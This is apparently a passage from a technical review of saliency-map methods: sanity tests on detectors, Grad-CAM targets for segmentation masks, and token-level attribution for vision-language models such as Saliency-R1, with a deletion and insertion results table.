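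On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random. This pattern kept the structural similarity to the original map fairly high, even though the pattern's centre shifted across the image.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that passing depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, but their evidence is limited. The weight test used 15 images and partly subjective criteria, and the paper states both that all the methods passed and that Faster R-CNN failed. The criteria also reward change, which Binder and colleagues showed can favour noisy maps. The label test used only one detector, and none of the methods failed it.

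### Masks: which pixels to add up

A segmentation network computes logits for every pixel. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) gets a single number by summing one class's logits over a chosen set of pixels, M, and uses that sum in the Grad-CAM formula. M can be a single pixel, an object or the whole image.

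The choice of M can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose a feature raises the "sky" logit by 1 at each of two sky pixels and lowers it by 2 at each of two road pixels. The feature then raises the target by 2 if M contains only the sky pixels, but lowers it by 2 if M contains all four pixels.

M limits which outputs the map explains, but not where highlights appear. Vinogradova and colleagues note that the map for a single pixel can extend beyond that pixel's receptive field, because the pixel affects only the channel weights. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) addresses such inaccuracies with HiResCAM's weighting, which gives no score to activations that cannot affect the chosen pixel.

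In one street scene, the map for "sky" most strongly highlighted a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues suggest that trees may help the network recognise sky, but averaging the gradients could also have produced the highlight. Replacing the tree and recomputing the same sum of "sky" logits would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the network's own predicted mask as M. If the network misses a polyp completely, M is empty, the target is zero and the map is blank, so the method cannot explain such an error. The paper says its target ensures that the map highlights regions that contribute to the polyp's segmentation and not background artefacts, but the choice of M cannot ensure this.

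The polyp maps also come from the last feature maps before the output. Vinogradova and colleagues found that maps look more like the predicted mask when they come from layers closer to the output. A neat outline of the polyp may therefore add little information beyond the predicted mask.

*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of driving scenes, requires the contributions to add up to the score. Grad-CAM maps of masks do not generally meet this requirement.

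### Text: one map per token

A vision-language model answers questions about an image by generating one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Each token's probability depends on the image and the earlier tokens. After "a man holding a tennis", the model can predict "racket" from the text alone, so the saliency map for "racket" may highlight little of the racket even if the image determined the earlier words.

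A natural target for a whole answer is its log-probability:

log p(answer) = the sum over tokens t of log p(token t, given the image and the earlier tokens).

With a linear attribution method, the map of this sum is the sum of the token maps.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes token maps without gradients. A token's logit in a transformer is a sum of many terms, some of which come directly from attention to individual image patches. For each patch, the method adds up these terms over all layers and attention heads, leaving out indirect effects, and sets negative totals to zero.

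One method is for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To trace the image's influence through the reasoning, the method multiplies the attention weights between the image and the reasoning by those between the reasoning and the answer. It then adds up the maps of the answer tokens.

Dropping negative values before adding can change the result. If a patch adds 2 to one token's logit and subtracts 2 from another's, the signed scores sum to 0, but the combined map shows 2 because the negative score was dropped. Gong and colleagues also say that tokens the model is unsure about count for less because their logits are small. However, the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a small logit does not by itself mean low confidence.

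The maps were tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, by removing or restoring pixels and recording the log-likelihood of the model's original response. The log-likelihood is scaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the full image 100. The table shows results for 1,000 captioned photographs. ATTN-LRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and TAM is another method designed for vision-language models.

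| Method | Deletion, 5% of pixels (lower is better) | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 15% (higher is better) | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 50.3 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |

Saliency-R1's maps did best on deletion here, but not on insertion. On another of the three collections, ATTN-LRP did better at 30% deletion (44.6 against 49.2). The test is also only a partial match for the maps, because it measures log-likelihoods while the maps explain raw logits. Gong and colleagues concede that their maps may be less faithful than those from gradients or masking. They chose the method for its speed because they needed maps during training.

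That training rewarded the model for correct answers, the right format and keeping its saliency inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant regions. For the 7B version, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 19.3% to 30.1% on test images. As with CAST, this increase alone is weak evidence, because the training rewarded it directly.

Adding noise to the images gives better evidence. With moderate noise on the foreground, accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points for the trained model and 10.0 for the original. The trained model seems to rely more on the foreground, although it had also been fine-tuned in other ways. Gong and colleagues also say that background noise hurt the trained model less than the original, but its accuracy fell by at least as many percentage points.
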